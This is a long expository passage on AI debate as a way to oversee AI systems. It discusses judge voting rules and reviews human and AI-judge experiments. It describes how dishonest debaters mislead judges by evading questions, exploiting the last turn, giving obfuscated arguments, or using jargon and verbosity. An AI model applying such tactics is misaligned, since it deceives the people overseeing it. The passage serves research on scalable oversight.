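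By this measure, 11 jurors are worth 5.5 independent ones if the correlation between their errors is 0.1, and barely more than one if it is 0.95. Repeated votes from a single AI model can be close to the worst case. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations between 0.94 and 0.97 for juries of copies of one Qwen3 model. Juries that mixed different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors. Averaging eight votes from one judge model, as Kenton and colleagues did in their training runs, may therefore remove random variation in the verdicts but won't correct mistakes the model makes consistently. People may differ from one another more than copies of a model do, which experiments with human juries could test.

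### Reading the whole exchange

Barnes and colleagues began with debates in free-text messages of up to 350 characters, which the judge read in full. They found that these debates didn't work reliably, even when very able and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject, and the judges lost track of which objections had been answered. The team wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time within ten minutes. They didn't expect free-text debates to meet that target, so they introduced the rule about the last round.

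But a judge who reads the whole exchange can notice things that a judge who rules only on the last claim can't. In the hospital debate, Alice's totals were correct but misleading. If the debate had narrowed to whether her figure for South was right, she would have won. Barnes and Christiano added a question to each round about which answer the claims support, so that the honest debater could challenge a misleading implication as well as a false statement. A judge who read both arguments about the water pipes might also have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler. The OpenAI team didn't want to rely on this, because weighing two large arguments seemed less likely to work in subjects the judge doesn't understand.

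A short debate can help a weak judge without narrowing the argument. In the 2026 training runs of Kenton and colleagues, the judge read every turn. When they weakened the judge and let Alice reply to Bob's criticism, her solutions were nearly as accurate as those she produced under the standard judge without a reply.

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2024, combines features of both approaches. The debaters have to write out a complete argument that a human could check at every point, but the judge checks only a few points. In the earlier software example, the author would have to document every part of the code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. An honest debater with limited computing power can then always win, but the protocol doesn't work when the argument is too long to write out.

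These designs call for different tests of comprehension. If a judge reads the whole exchange, an experimenter can ask them to restate both cases. A judge who rules only on the last claim could fail that test and still give the right verdict for a good reason. The experimenter could more fairly ask that judge what the last claim meant, why the verdict depended on it, and whether Bob could have found an error anywhere else. To answer the question about Bob, most judges would have to rely on what the developers had told them.

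## Whether the verdict should follow the judge's own belief

Developers can tell a judge how to vote, even though they cannot order it to believe something. Whether they should do so depends partly on how the verdict will be used. During training, it sets the debaters' rewards. Later, someone may rely on it to make a decision, such as choosing a hospital.

### Belief and acceptance

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief from acceptance in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). To believe a claim, in his sense, is to be disposed to feel that it is true when one thinks about it. To accept it is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context, whether or not it feels true. Acceptance is voluntary and all-or-nothing, whereas people cannot choose their beliefs and hold them more or less strongly. A judge can therefore accept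 a claim for the purposes of a verdict without believing it.

Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, describes an American football captain who has to guess the opponents' next play. Experience suggests a run through the middle, so the captain accepts that this is coming and lines up the defence to meet it, without feeling sure. The captain could not accept just anything, such as that the quarterback will run the wrong way. Alston disagrees with Cohen about whether reasoning from a claim is also part of believing it, but both allow for someone who has to act while unsure, as a judge often does.

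Cohen thought a jury's verdict should declare what the jurors accept rather than what they believe. Ho (2025), in *Should We Be Convicting People We Don't Believe to Be Guilty?*, proposes instead that a trial judge should ask whether *one would be justified* in believing the defendant guilty, given the evidence before the court and the law's restrictions on using it. Because of these restrictions, the verdict can differ from what the judge believes. Ho cites a section of Singapore's Sedition Act that barred convicting anyone on the uncorroborated word of a single witness, so a judge who rightly believed such a witness would still have had to acquit.

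Singapore's drug law can have the opposite effect. If someone has more than two grammes of diamorphine (heroin), the court must presume that they meant to traffic in it unless they prove otherwise. Suppose the defendant says the drug was for personal use, and this is slightly more likely to be false than true. The judge must convict, although the evidence does not justify believing that the defendant meant to traffic. Ho objects that the law defines the offence by its purpose, and the judge convicts without having established that purpose. A similar objection applies to a debate rule that lets unrefuted claims stand, because the verdict declares Alice's answer right when the judge has established only that Bob did not refute her.

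### Judges who set their opinions aside

Judges in competitive debating are supposed to set aside their own opinions. The World Universities Debating Championships' *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) asks judges to imagine themselves as an "ordinary intelligent voter" who has no view on the topic, reads newspapers but no specialist literature, and can follow a sophisticated argument once somebody explains it. Judges credit any argument that is not wildly implausible or contradictory unless the other side rebuts it, and they do not supply the rebuttal themselves. The manual's reason is that results would otherwise depend as much on who was judging as on how the teams performed. Judges at the World Schools Debating Championships are also expected to put aside their opinions, and to be able to summarise the debate fairly, if only to themselves, before they evaluate it.

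In the hospital debate, these rules would have made Pavel disregard his aunt's operation, and Joan could not have given a fair summary. But Martin would have broken the rules, because he found the footnote that Bob had not mentioned and used it to refute Alice's charge on Bob's behalf. A judge following WUDC's rule would have had to credit the charge, because it was plausible and nobody had answered it.

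Judges in a debating competition can set their own opinions aside because the competition tests debating skill. The organisers assign the sides, and a team that draws the weaker one must still have a chance of winning. In AI debate, the debater with the false answer should lose however well it argues. Judges there should set their own opinions aside only if doing so teaches the debaters to be honest.

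### An honest vote as a training signal

In 2020 the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argued that the most natural instruction for a judge, to vote for whichever answer seems more likely to be true, leads the judge to give the debaters poor feedback both early and late in training.

Early in training, neither debater in the list-adding example is reliable, so the judge has no reason to believe their subtotals or the objections to them. A debater who splits the list therefore gains nothing and does not learn to do it again. Exposing a lie also gains a debater little, because when both debaters are poor, Alice's lie is weak evidence that Bob is right. The judge also cannot reward a better argument that fails to change the verdict.

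Late in training the judge trusts the debaters too much. Suppose Alice answers first and has learned to pick the right answer in 95 per cent of debates, which usually leaves Bob with a wrong one. Suppose also that Bob can expose a false statement by Alice in 20 per cent of the debates where her answer is right and 80 per cent of those where it is wrong. After he exposes one, her answer still has an 83 per cent chance of being right. The judge may reasonably treat the false statement as a slip that doesn't affect her answer, and an honest judge votes for her. Alice can therefore lie without losing, and training no longer gives her a reason to stay honest.

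Vanessa Kosoy, who defended honest voting in the same discussion, was considering yes-or-no questions with a fixed side for each debater. The judge then cannot infer who is right from who answered first, and Demski agreed that this greatly reduces the problem. For the early stage, Kosoy suggested first training the debaters on records of human debates. But with fixed sides, one debater in every debate has to defend a falsehood, so training cannot lead both to tell the truth. The method therefore depends on whether judges, given enough time, usually recognize the false case as false.

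Demski also considered two stricter rules. Under the first, familiar from school debating, a claim stands unless somebody answers it, and an answer stands unless somebody answers that. Demski called this rule terrible because it rewards whoever speaks last, as Alice did in the hospital debate. Demski later suggested ending debates at random, so that no debater knows which turn is the last. If every turn has a 10 per cent chance of ending the debate, every claim has a 90 per cent chance of getting a reply.

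Under the second rule, the first debater to state a falsehood loses, where a falsehood is anything the judge considers false after hearing the opponent. If neither debater states one, the judge votes honestly. Demski at first thought this rule would encourage honesty, but it also rewards saying as little as possible. In an imagined debate about the sum of a list, the first debater says 92 and gives no support. The second debater says 91, the sum of 50 for the first half of the list and 41 for the other half. The first debater calls this a lie, declines to explain, and points out that the judge has more reason to trust whoever answered first. The judge cannot add up either half, so the subtotals only give the second debater more claims to defend, and the first debater wins.

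### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate, replied that the judge should consider how many rounds remain. When no rounds are left, the judge makes a best guess. If $N+1$ rounds remain and nobody challenges a statement, the judge assumes that the debater who made it could have defended it in a debate of $N$ rounds. If somebody challenges it, the debaters spend the remaining rounds on that dispute.

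Christiano's rule changes the result of Demski's imagined debate. If the subtotals of 50 and 41 are right, the first debater loses by challenging them, since the debaters can keep splitting the list until the judge can add what is left. If the first debater does not challenge them, the judge treats them as defensible and prefers the answer with support. The judge has then accepted the subtotals in Cohen's sense, without having to feel that they are true. The rule also gives a claim made in the final turn no credit for going unanswered. Alice made her charge that South graded its own patients when Bob had no turn left, so the judge would have had to assess it on its merits.

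Barnes and colleagues gave judges similar instructions in 2019. Judges were told that if the debaters stopped before the last permitted round, they should assume there was no obvious objection left that they would probably have upheld. The team knew that this assumption could be false, and that their assumption that one debater is perfectly honest could be too. They argued that honesty is still the best strategy if judges prefer an honest debater to any dishonest opponent more than half the time, however judges vote when both debaters lie. But early in training both debaters may often lie or blunder, and the team had not worked out how assuming honesty would affect what the debaters learned.

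Christiano similarly conceded that his assumption does not hold at the beginning of training, and that even at the end, silence shows only that neither debater expected to gain much from a challenge. He called it an open research question how much a judge may infer from two rival answers that could both survive a debate of $N$ rounds. He hoped the inferences would become stronger as $N$ grew, but did not think a more exact rule was the most important need for the experiments at the time.

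Demski's case against simply voting for what seems true is strong when the debaters choose their own answers. Christiano's rule gives them a better reason to support their claims, but a verdict under it is credible only if the debaters can find and challenge false ones. This condition fails most clearly with obfuscated arguments, where Bob may know that Alice is wrong but have no particular step to challenge.

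### When an unanswered argument deserves no belief

Anyone who acts on the answer needs to know whether it is true, whatever rule the judge voted by. A judge who follows an argument and finds nothing wrong with it may still have reason not to believe it. Scott Alexander explains in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* why he stopped believing such arguments in one subject. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and thought it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them so devastating that he could not believe he had ever agreed with Velikovsky. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and this went on for several more rounds.

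Alexander escaped by reading other writers of the same kind. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, another to a change in the Earth's orbit, and another to a lost Ice Age civilisation. Each seemed to have proved his case, but they could not all be right. Alexander concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and decided to side with the professors. If somebody now offers him a new theory of the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind. He had in effect read a long debate, with each side answering the other, and it had only made him agree with whichever side he read last.

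Alexander justifies this policy by an argument about probability. If false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, then the fact that an argument sounds convincing is no evidence for its conclusion. Bayes' rule makes this exact. For any evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid E)}{P(\text{false}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{true})}{P(E\mid\text{false})}$$

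Suppose a judge hears a case for each of 2,000 answers. Half the answers are true, so the judge starts with a belief of 0.5 in each. The judge finds the case convincing for 90 per cent of the true answers and 60 per cent of the false ones. An opponent then tries to rebut the convincing cases, and visibly succeeds against 20 per cent of those for true answers and 70 per cent of those for false ones.

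| | True answers | False answers | Belief that the answer is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any argument | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| The case is convincing | 900 | 600 | 0.6 |
| The case also survives rebuttal | 720 | 180 | 0.8 |

If the judge found 90 per cent of the cases convincing for true and false answers alike, 900 of each would pass, and the judge's belief would stay at 0.5 before the rebuttals. Alexander was in this position with Velikovsky. Such a judge could still learn from whether a case survives rebuttal. At the rates above, 720 true answers and 270 false ones would survive, raising belief to 0.73.

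But only the defeats that the judge can see count. If the judge sees half the true answers and half the false ones defeated, 450 true answers and 300 false ones remain, and the judge's belief stays at 0.6. Even if all of Bob's rebuttals of false answers are sound and all his rebuttals of true ones are tricks, that doesn't help a judge who finds both kinds equally convincing, as Alexander did.

To use this reasoning, judges need some idea of how often false cases convince them. Alexander's comparison of incompatible theories suggests a way to estimate this without knowing which answers are true. An experimenter could have a debater argue for one answer to half the judges and for the opposite answer to the other half. Suppose 95 per cent of all the judges were convinced. Even if that included everyone who heard the true case, it would also have to include at least 90 per cent of those who heard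 the false one. The estimate would soon be out of date if the debaters were still learning to persuade.

### Trusting the source

People who cannot assess an argument often consider who is making it. In *Can arguments change minds?*, Dutilh Novaes describes three stages. An argument must come to a person's attention, the person must choose to engage with its source, and only then does the person assess its content. The choice depends on whether the person trusts the source's competence and goodwill. Dutilh Novaes thinks the source may matter more than the quality of the argument.

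One of Dutilh Novaes's examples is Derek Black, whose family raised him to be a leader of American white supremacism. At college, a group of Jewish students invited him to their Shabbat dinners after others had shunned him. When he cited 12 studies on race and IQ, they answered, by his account, with 150 newer and better ones and explained the statistics. Over a year or two he gave up one claim after another. Dutilh Novaes argues that he took these arguments seriously because he had come to respect the people who made them. But she notes that trusting a source can also lead people to false beliefs, and that people can reasonably ignore a source they suspect of ill will.

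Trust of this kind is little help to a judge in AI debate, who has to listen to both sides. The debaters may both be highly competent, and are often copies of one model. Training rewards each for winning, so the judge has no reason to assume goodwill in either. This justifies some suspicion of Alice and Bob, but equal suspicion does not favour either answer. The judge can only trust the competition between them, which means trusting that Bob would have attacked a flaw in Alice's case and that the judge would have recognised the flaw.

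How far a judge should trust the competition may depend on the subject. Dutilh Novaes reports that discussion among peers clearly helps with problems that have a single answer within a shared framework, such as those in mathematics, but that there is no conclusive evidence that it helps with questions about values. A judge may therefore have good reason to believe a mathematical argument that survives a debate, and much less reason to believe a moral argument that does.

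### The cost of distrusting arguments

When Alexander ignored Velikovsky's arguments, he could rely on the consensus of historians. If that consensus gave a theory a 1 per cent chance of being true, and false theories of that kind were as convincing as true ones, he should still have given it 1 per cent after reading the book. A debate judge who starts at 0.5 has no such consensus. Such a judge does no worse than a coin toss by following uninformative arguments, but loses accuracy by ignoring informative ones. In the example of the 2,000 answers, a judge who called an answer true if the case for it was convincing and survived rebuttal, and false otherwise, would judge 720 true answers and 820 false ones correctly, or 77 per cent of the total. A judge who ignored the arguments would get half right.

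Following the arguments would be worse than ignoring them only if false cases were more convincing than true ones. If 80 per cent of true cases and 90 per cent of false ones convinced the judge, finding a case convincing would lower the probability that it was true from 0.5 to 0.47.

A judge who ignores the arguments also affects training. If the judge never changes their initial opinion, the debater who agrees with it always wins, so debaters learn to say what judges already think. If the judge always gives each side a probability of 0.5 and the reward depends on that probability, both debaters receive the same reward whatever they say, so neither has a reason to argue better.

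Judges could instead ask for more evidence before they believe a surprising conclusion. Alexander approves of doctors who ignore exciting new studies until further studies and reviews have confirmed them. Similarly, a judge could ask for a second attempt at rebuttal. If that attempt were independent of the first and had the same rates of success, its failure would raise the judge's belief from 0.8 to 0.91. A copy of Bob would probably miss whatever Bob had missed, so its failure would raise the judge's belief much less.

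Alexander trusts his own reason in most matters, but not when he faces notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks most people are right to be more guarded, because otherwise any politician or swindler could talk them into anything. But he is glad that some people still follow arguments to strange conclusions. They are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but he thinks they are also the only people who can discover that a belief everyone takes for granted is wrong.

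Developers want debate to work when an AI system has made a discovery of this kind and its supervisors cannot check it unaided. The true answer may seem to the judge much as Velikovsky's theory seemed to Alexander, a surprising and well-argued claim in an unfamiliar field. A judge who has learned to ignore every argument for such a claim will reject the discovery too.

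## Experiments with human judges

Researchers who test debate on people use questions whose answers they already know. They can then count how often judges reach the right answer after a debate, and how often judges who started with the right answer switch to a wrong one.

### Early experiments with long stories

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people hard questions about long passages, together with an argument for the right answer and an argument for a wrong one. The arguments did not make people more accurate. In a follow-up, each side also answered the other, and that did not help either. Carro and colleagues describe both experiments as short debates without full access to the information.

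Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 from longer debates about stories hidden from the judge. Judges were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. The researchers traced 46 per cent of judges' errors in debates between people to mistakes by the honest debater. In consultancies with human experts, they traced 52 per cent of errors to experts who kept the relevant evidence from the judge. More skill should help an honest debater avoid mistakes, but it should also help a dishonest consultant hide evidence.

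Two of the researchers judged 36 of the debates and were right every time. One of them concluded that more careful judges could have avoided many of the errors in debates, but not those in consultancies. That may be true, but these two knew the game far better than an ordinary judge would, and they could rely on certified quotations from the story. In an experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people who judged AI debaters on the same sort of question were right 88 per cent of the time. Both experiments had an information gap, so part of the judges' gain may have come from the facts alone.

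### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which many people already had firm opinions. They screened 650 people and selected 34 judges who accepted the scientific consensus on it and 34 who were sceptical. The judges assessed specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block airborne viruses less well than surgical masks. In a debate, two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued for "true" and "false" over three rounds, citing reference sources, and the judge could question either. In a consultancy, one copy argued alone.

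Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. The published version of the paper adds human judgments of claims about climate change. Rahman and colleagues report there that debate's advantage over consultancy was 4 to 10 percentage points across the two subjects.

They also say that debate helped judges with mainstream views the most. Those judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, compared with 4.7 points for sceptics. But debate itself raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The groups differed in how they responded to consultancy, where a lone adviser made mainstream judges about 7 points less accurate and sceptics 5 points more accurate. Even that difference is uncertain, because the test of whether the format's effect depended on the judge's views was not significant (p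 = 0.13).

The sceptics were also almost as accurate as the others at the start (62 per cent compared with 64). A person's general attitude to COVID-19 was evidently a poor guide to how well they would judge these claims, so the experiment was a weaker test of prejudice than its design suggests.

Debate's advantage over consultancy came mostly from judges who were right to begin with. Rahman and colleagues grouped judges by their initial confidence. Across these groups, 27 to 41 per cent of initially right answers became wrong after a consultancy, compared with 12 to 20 per cent after a debate. For initially wrong answers, the two formats did not differ significantly at any level of confidence. Having an opponent in the debate seems to have helped judges keep right answers more than it helped them correct wrong ones.

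The consultancies also show how well people can tell a true case from a false one without an opposing debater's help. Consultants arguing for the right answer changed the minds of judges who had it wrong in 75 per cent of sessions, while consultants arguing for the wrong answer changed the minds of judges who had it right in 51 per cent. By Bayes' rule, learning that a consultant has changed a judge's mind therefore multiplies the odds that the consultant is right by only about 1.5.

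Judges were overconfident in both formats, especially when they reported confidence above 80 per cent. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a judge who always reported 50 per cent would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancies and 0.231 after debates, so even after debates they did only slightly better than if they had always reported 50 per cent.

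The same 68 people took part in 896 sessions, and a judge who is careless in one session is likely to be careless in others. Several of the significance tests treat the sessions as independent, so some of these comparisons are less certain than they look.

### One debate each

Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each person a single debate or consultancy. The questions covered ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as quantum computers, synthetic embryo models and "mirror" molecules. People first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. Then they chose between two specific statements, read three short rounds of argument, and chose again. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people who began with the right general belief and people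 who began with the wrong one.

In a debate about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights. One debater wrote that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976 and that the ban kept it off profitable routes. The other argued that nobody can ban something that does not exist, and that the government had only paid for research and given up. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from and no software checked their claims, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde had to decide which account to believe.

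The table shows the results for five groups, with the numbers of people calculated from the published percentages. Two of the groups later discussed the debate, and their figures are from before the discussion.

| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 (51%) | 39 (49%) | 16 | 18 | 57 to 73 |
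| Debate | 92 | 38 (41%) | 53 (58%) | 19 | 4 | 58 to 68 |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 66 (52%) | 80 (63%) | 21 | 7 | 56 to 66 |
| Debate, before discussion with AI models | 105 | 53 (50%) | 57 (54%) | 18 | 14 | 63 to 71 |
| Debate, then a different question | 89 | 45 (51%) | 52 (58%) | 18 | 11 | 53 to 57 |

The headline result is that accuracy in the main debate group rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, which is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.028). But there were only two answers to choose from, so this group began well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The questions partly explain the low start, because each false statement was designed to appeal to people who held the false general belief, and those people began at 20 per cent. However, the other groups had the same kinds of question and started near 50 per cent, so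 chance may also have lowered the main group's starting score.

A group with an unusually low first score will probably do somewhat better the second time, even if its members only guess again. In this group, 23 people changed their answers. If their changes had been unrelated to the truth, about 13 or 14 would have moved to the right answer and 9 or 10 away from it, for a net gain of about 4. The actual gain was 15, so guessing again accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

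It is less clear that the judges ended up accurate. They answered 53 of 92 questions correctly, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9 times in 100. Judges who started with the wrong general belief improved the most but were still right only 44 per cent of the time. If a developer had used these verdicts to reward the debaters, the false side would have won 42 per cent of the debates.

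Adding the two groups that later held discussions strengthens the evidence for debate but lowers the estimated benefit. All 324 people in the three groups answered the same question before and after reading a debate. Together they went from 48 to 59 per cent correct, as 58 people switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it. Random guessing would match their final score only about once in a thousand attempts. The gain of 10 points is probably a better estimate of the debates' effect than the headline figure of 16 points.

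The comparison with consultancy is weaker. Judges in the main debate group finished 9 points above those who had read a consultancy, a difference that chance could easily produce with so few people. The debate group also improved by about 19 points more, but it had more room to improve. Carro and colleagues had no group that answered twice without reading anything, so they could not measure how much people change their answers on reflection alone.

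### Confidence, voting and discussion

Consultancy increased people's confidence the most but left them slightly less accurate. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy after debates. Debate readers whose confidence was at least 75 out of 100 were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all debate readers. A developer could therefore discard verdicts given with low confidence, but a threshold of 85 would discard nearly three-quarters of all verdicts, and a quarter of the rest would still be wrong.

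Carro and colleagues also looked at what would happen if judges voted. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority answer. The majority was right in 43 per cent of groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy was 46 per cent before the debate and 65 per cent after it, the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people.

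These people never voted together, and they are largely the same people as in the table, so the result is not fresh evidence that debate works. Much of it follows from arithmetic. If three independent judges each have a probability $p$ of being right, their majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

Voting exaggerates judges' existing tendency to be right or wrong. It raises accuracy from 59 to 63 per cent, but lowers it from 45 to 43 per cent. It therefore made the starting accuracy look worse and the final accuracy look better.

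Discussing the debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Judges who talked it over in small groups for a few minutes were right 63 per cent of the time beforehand and 62 per cent afterwards, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Judges who discussed it with two AI models, one arguing for each answer, gained 3 points in accuracy, which was not statistically significant, and 5 in confidence.

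### Answering a different question

After the supersonic debate, some people had to answer a related question, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. They could work out the answer if they had learned from the debate that Concorde carried passengers, but would have less information to use if they had only noticed which debater sounded better.

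People who answered a new question scored 58.4 per cent, almost the same as those who answered the question that the debaters had argued about. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over. But 58.4 per cent is not significantly better than chance (95 per cent confidence interval 49 to 67). The similarity between the two groups is also weak evidence. The confidence interval for the difference between them runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the debates may have helped just as much with the new question or hardly at all.

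People also answered different questions before and after the debate, so a rise in accuracy could mean that the second question was easier. Those who began with the right general belief did slightly worse on the second question, scoring 71 per cent compared with 73 per cent on the first. The whole increase came from people who began with the wrong belief.

Even a clear success would not have shown what the judges had understood. The researchers told each debater to argue consistently from a general position, so a judge who accepted the false debater's position would also apply it to the new question. The test measures how far a change of belief spreads to other questions, and a judge might apply a belief to a new question without being able to defend it.

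### AI models as judges of the same subjects

Carro and colleagues gave debates on the same subjects to AI judges, with less consistent results. When they did not alter the models' beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o changed little. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48 per cent, about the level of guessing.

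The paper's title says that humans correct their judgments through debate and weaker AI models do not. This is a fair description of the changes, but readers could wrongly infer that people ended up more accurate. Debate raised people's accuracy to 58 per cent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's to 79 per cent. The models had probably been trained on most of the facts, so they had less to gain. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. If so, some of the human improvement came from learning facts, such as that Concorde existed, and less of it from weighing arguments.

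To make the models resemble people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also told them what to believe about each general subject. Debate tended to push Claude Sonnet 4 further towards its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91 to 93 per cent when that belief was true and fell from 13 to 8 per cent when it was false, though neither change was significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy instead rose from 4 to 20 per cent when its assigned belief was false. These results are hard to compare with human stubbornness. The instructions told the models to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a model that kept its assigned belief may have been following instructions.

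Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges with human-like backgrounds and beliefs. GPT-4o judged 78.5 per cent of the COVID-19 claims correctly when its instructions described a particular person and the debaters knew the description. Without a description, it judged 69.8 per cent correctly, about the same as the human judges. The debaters were also GPT-4o, so these judges were as capable as the debaters.

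Groups of AI judges did not gain from voting as groups of people did. Panels of seven were no better than panels of three. When Carro and colleagues required three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree on an answer, accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. In panels of copies that could disagree, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up in 26 per cent of cases, and a lone judge with the wrong answer gave it up in 18 per cent. In panels that mixed different models, lone judges gave up right answers in 19 per cent of cases and wrong answers in 26 per cent. The mixed panels also had more varied personal descriptions, so it is unclear which kind of variety mattered.

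### Changing the style of one side

Judges in these experiments could have responded to an argument's content or to its presentation. Liu and colleagues tried to change only the presentation. They had AI models debate who was guilty in four short detective stories, with one debater accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote parts of one side using either anchoring, verbosity, fallacious reasoning or jargon. The rewritten side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes the innocent suspect. Each of 369 people read one debate, without seeing the story, and chose a side.

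The devices moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The debater who spoke first won 67 per cent of verdicts when that debater's side was altered and 50 per cent when the other side was. The reported shift is half of this 17-point difference.

Oddly, the first speaker did best when neither case was altered, winning 71 per cent of the time. Altering the first speaker's case therefore had no visible benefit, and the whole effect appears in debates where the second speaker's case was altered. Only 72 people read an unaltered debate, so the 71 per cent could easily be wrong by 10 points. Even so, the analysis assumes that a device helps both speakers equally, and there is little support for that in the data.

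None of the four devices had a significant effect by itself. The estimated effects ranged from 7.1 points for fallacious reasoning to 11.1 for verbosity, with no evidence of a real difference between them. The study therefore shows that judges are sensitive to the devices as a group, but not which one a designer of debate rules should forbid.

Liu and colleagues also chose the altered debates for their effect. They tried each one on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the altered side and none changed away from it. Otherwise they generated it again. The 8.6 points therefore estimate the effect of devices that had already worked on at least one AI judge, and a debater who used jargon at random would probably gain less. This selection is still a reasonable model of the danger, because training also keeps whatever has persuaded judges before and can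 go through many more attempts.

### Noticing the altered side

After giving their verdicts, the judges said whether either side had seemed biased, a word the researchers used for features of style or reasoning that might sway a judge. Of the 297 people who read an altered debate, 88 correctly identified the altered side. Of those 88, 48 per cent had voted for the altered side, compared with 63 per cent of the others (p = 0.014).

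The question about bias came after the verdict, so the answers don't show that people who spot a trick can resist it. Someone who has just voted against a debater may be readier to call that debater biased. Many of the answers were also guesses. Of the people who read unaltered debates, 49 per cent said they had noticed bias, compared with 55 per cent of those who read altered ones.

People who identified the altered side were also no better at finding the culprit. They were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for everyone else. The altered side accused the right person in about half the debates, so a judge who marks down jargon and long-windedness will reject some true cases as well as some false ones. To do better, the judge must also see whether the argument itself is sound, as Martin did in the hospital debate when he found the footnote.

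Experience did not make people more accurate either. People who said they knew the device in their debate followed the altered side as often as people who did not. Those most familiar with detective stories were, if anything, less accurate, at 42 per cent compared with 58 per cent for those least familiar. Confidence did not predict accuracy in this experiment. People who chose one of the top two of seven confidence levels were right less than half the time, whereas Carro and colleagues found that confident judges were more often right.

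### Speaking order and physical evidence

Liu and colleagues report that judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the debater with the true answer spoke first and 41 per cent when that debater spoke second. They call the order balanced because the true side spoke first in two of the stories and the false side in the other two. But they never reversed the order within a story, so they were also comparing two pairs of stories, and the stories differed greatly in difficulty. Among judges who explained their verdicts, 72 and 66 per cent were right about the two stories in which the true side spoke first, against 51 and 29 per cent for the other two.

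Speaking first may still have been an advantage. In the unaltered debates, the first speaker won about 75 per cent of verdicts when right and 68 per cent when wrong. But there were only four stories, and the first speaker may have had the more convincing case in most of them. Reversing the speeches for half of each story's readers would show whether the order mattered. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time and presented each debate in both orders, so that any advantage from speaking order would not favour either answer.

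Difficulty also complicates the finding about physical evidence. The researchers analysed explanations from 242 people. Of the 56 who relied mainly on physical evidence, 77 per cent were right, compared with 46 per cent of the rest. The researchers suggest that directing judges to such evidence might help them.

In *The Diamond Necklace*, a colonel's baggy suit has pockets large enough to hide a necklace, but the thief is Fiona, a guest whose pointed heels leave dents in the carpet. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases, and the others in 4 of 16. Physical evidence helped here because the clue that mattered happened to be physical. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest, with 63 per cent right against 76 per cent. In the two hardest stories, only three people mentioned it.

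Of the judges who relied on physical evidence in altered debates, 69 per cent chose the altered side, so relying on it did not protect them from the devices either. One reader of the necklace story compared the two cases directly and voted for the wrong one, because the colonel's pockets seemed to offer a better opportunity than the marks on the carpet. This reader had evidently understood at least part of both arguments. The side accusing the colonel had been altered to be more verbose, but the reader's explanation does not show whether the extra words influenced the choice.

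### Measuring comprehension apart from the verdict

None of these three recent experiments measured how well judges understood the arguments. Rahman and colleagues asked judges to justify each verdict in writing but report no comprehension score. Carro and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check about an uncontroversial part of the subject. Liu and colleagues checked judges' grasp of the story with a single question about its central event. For the necklace story, the right answer was that a valuable necklace had gone missing. Only two of the 400 people failed the check. Joan would have passed a check like this because she knew the debate was about hospitals, even though she lost track of it at the percentages.

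Low accuracy in these studies could therefore mean that judges did not follow the arguments, or that they followed the false argument and believed it. Judges who cannot follow need simpler debates or more time, while those who follow and are misled need better rebuttals or some way to check the premises.

To tell understanding from persuasion, an experimenter would have to test judges' understanding of both cases after each speech, for example by having them pick from a list the fact that would refute the argument. Somebody who does not know how the judge voted should mark any written answers. With enough judges, the experimenter could compare how often people who understood a false argument came to believe it with how often people who understood a true one did.

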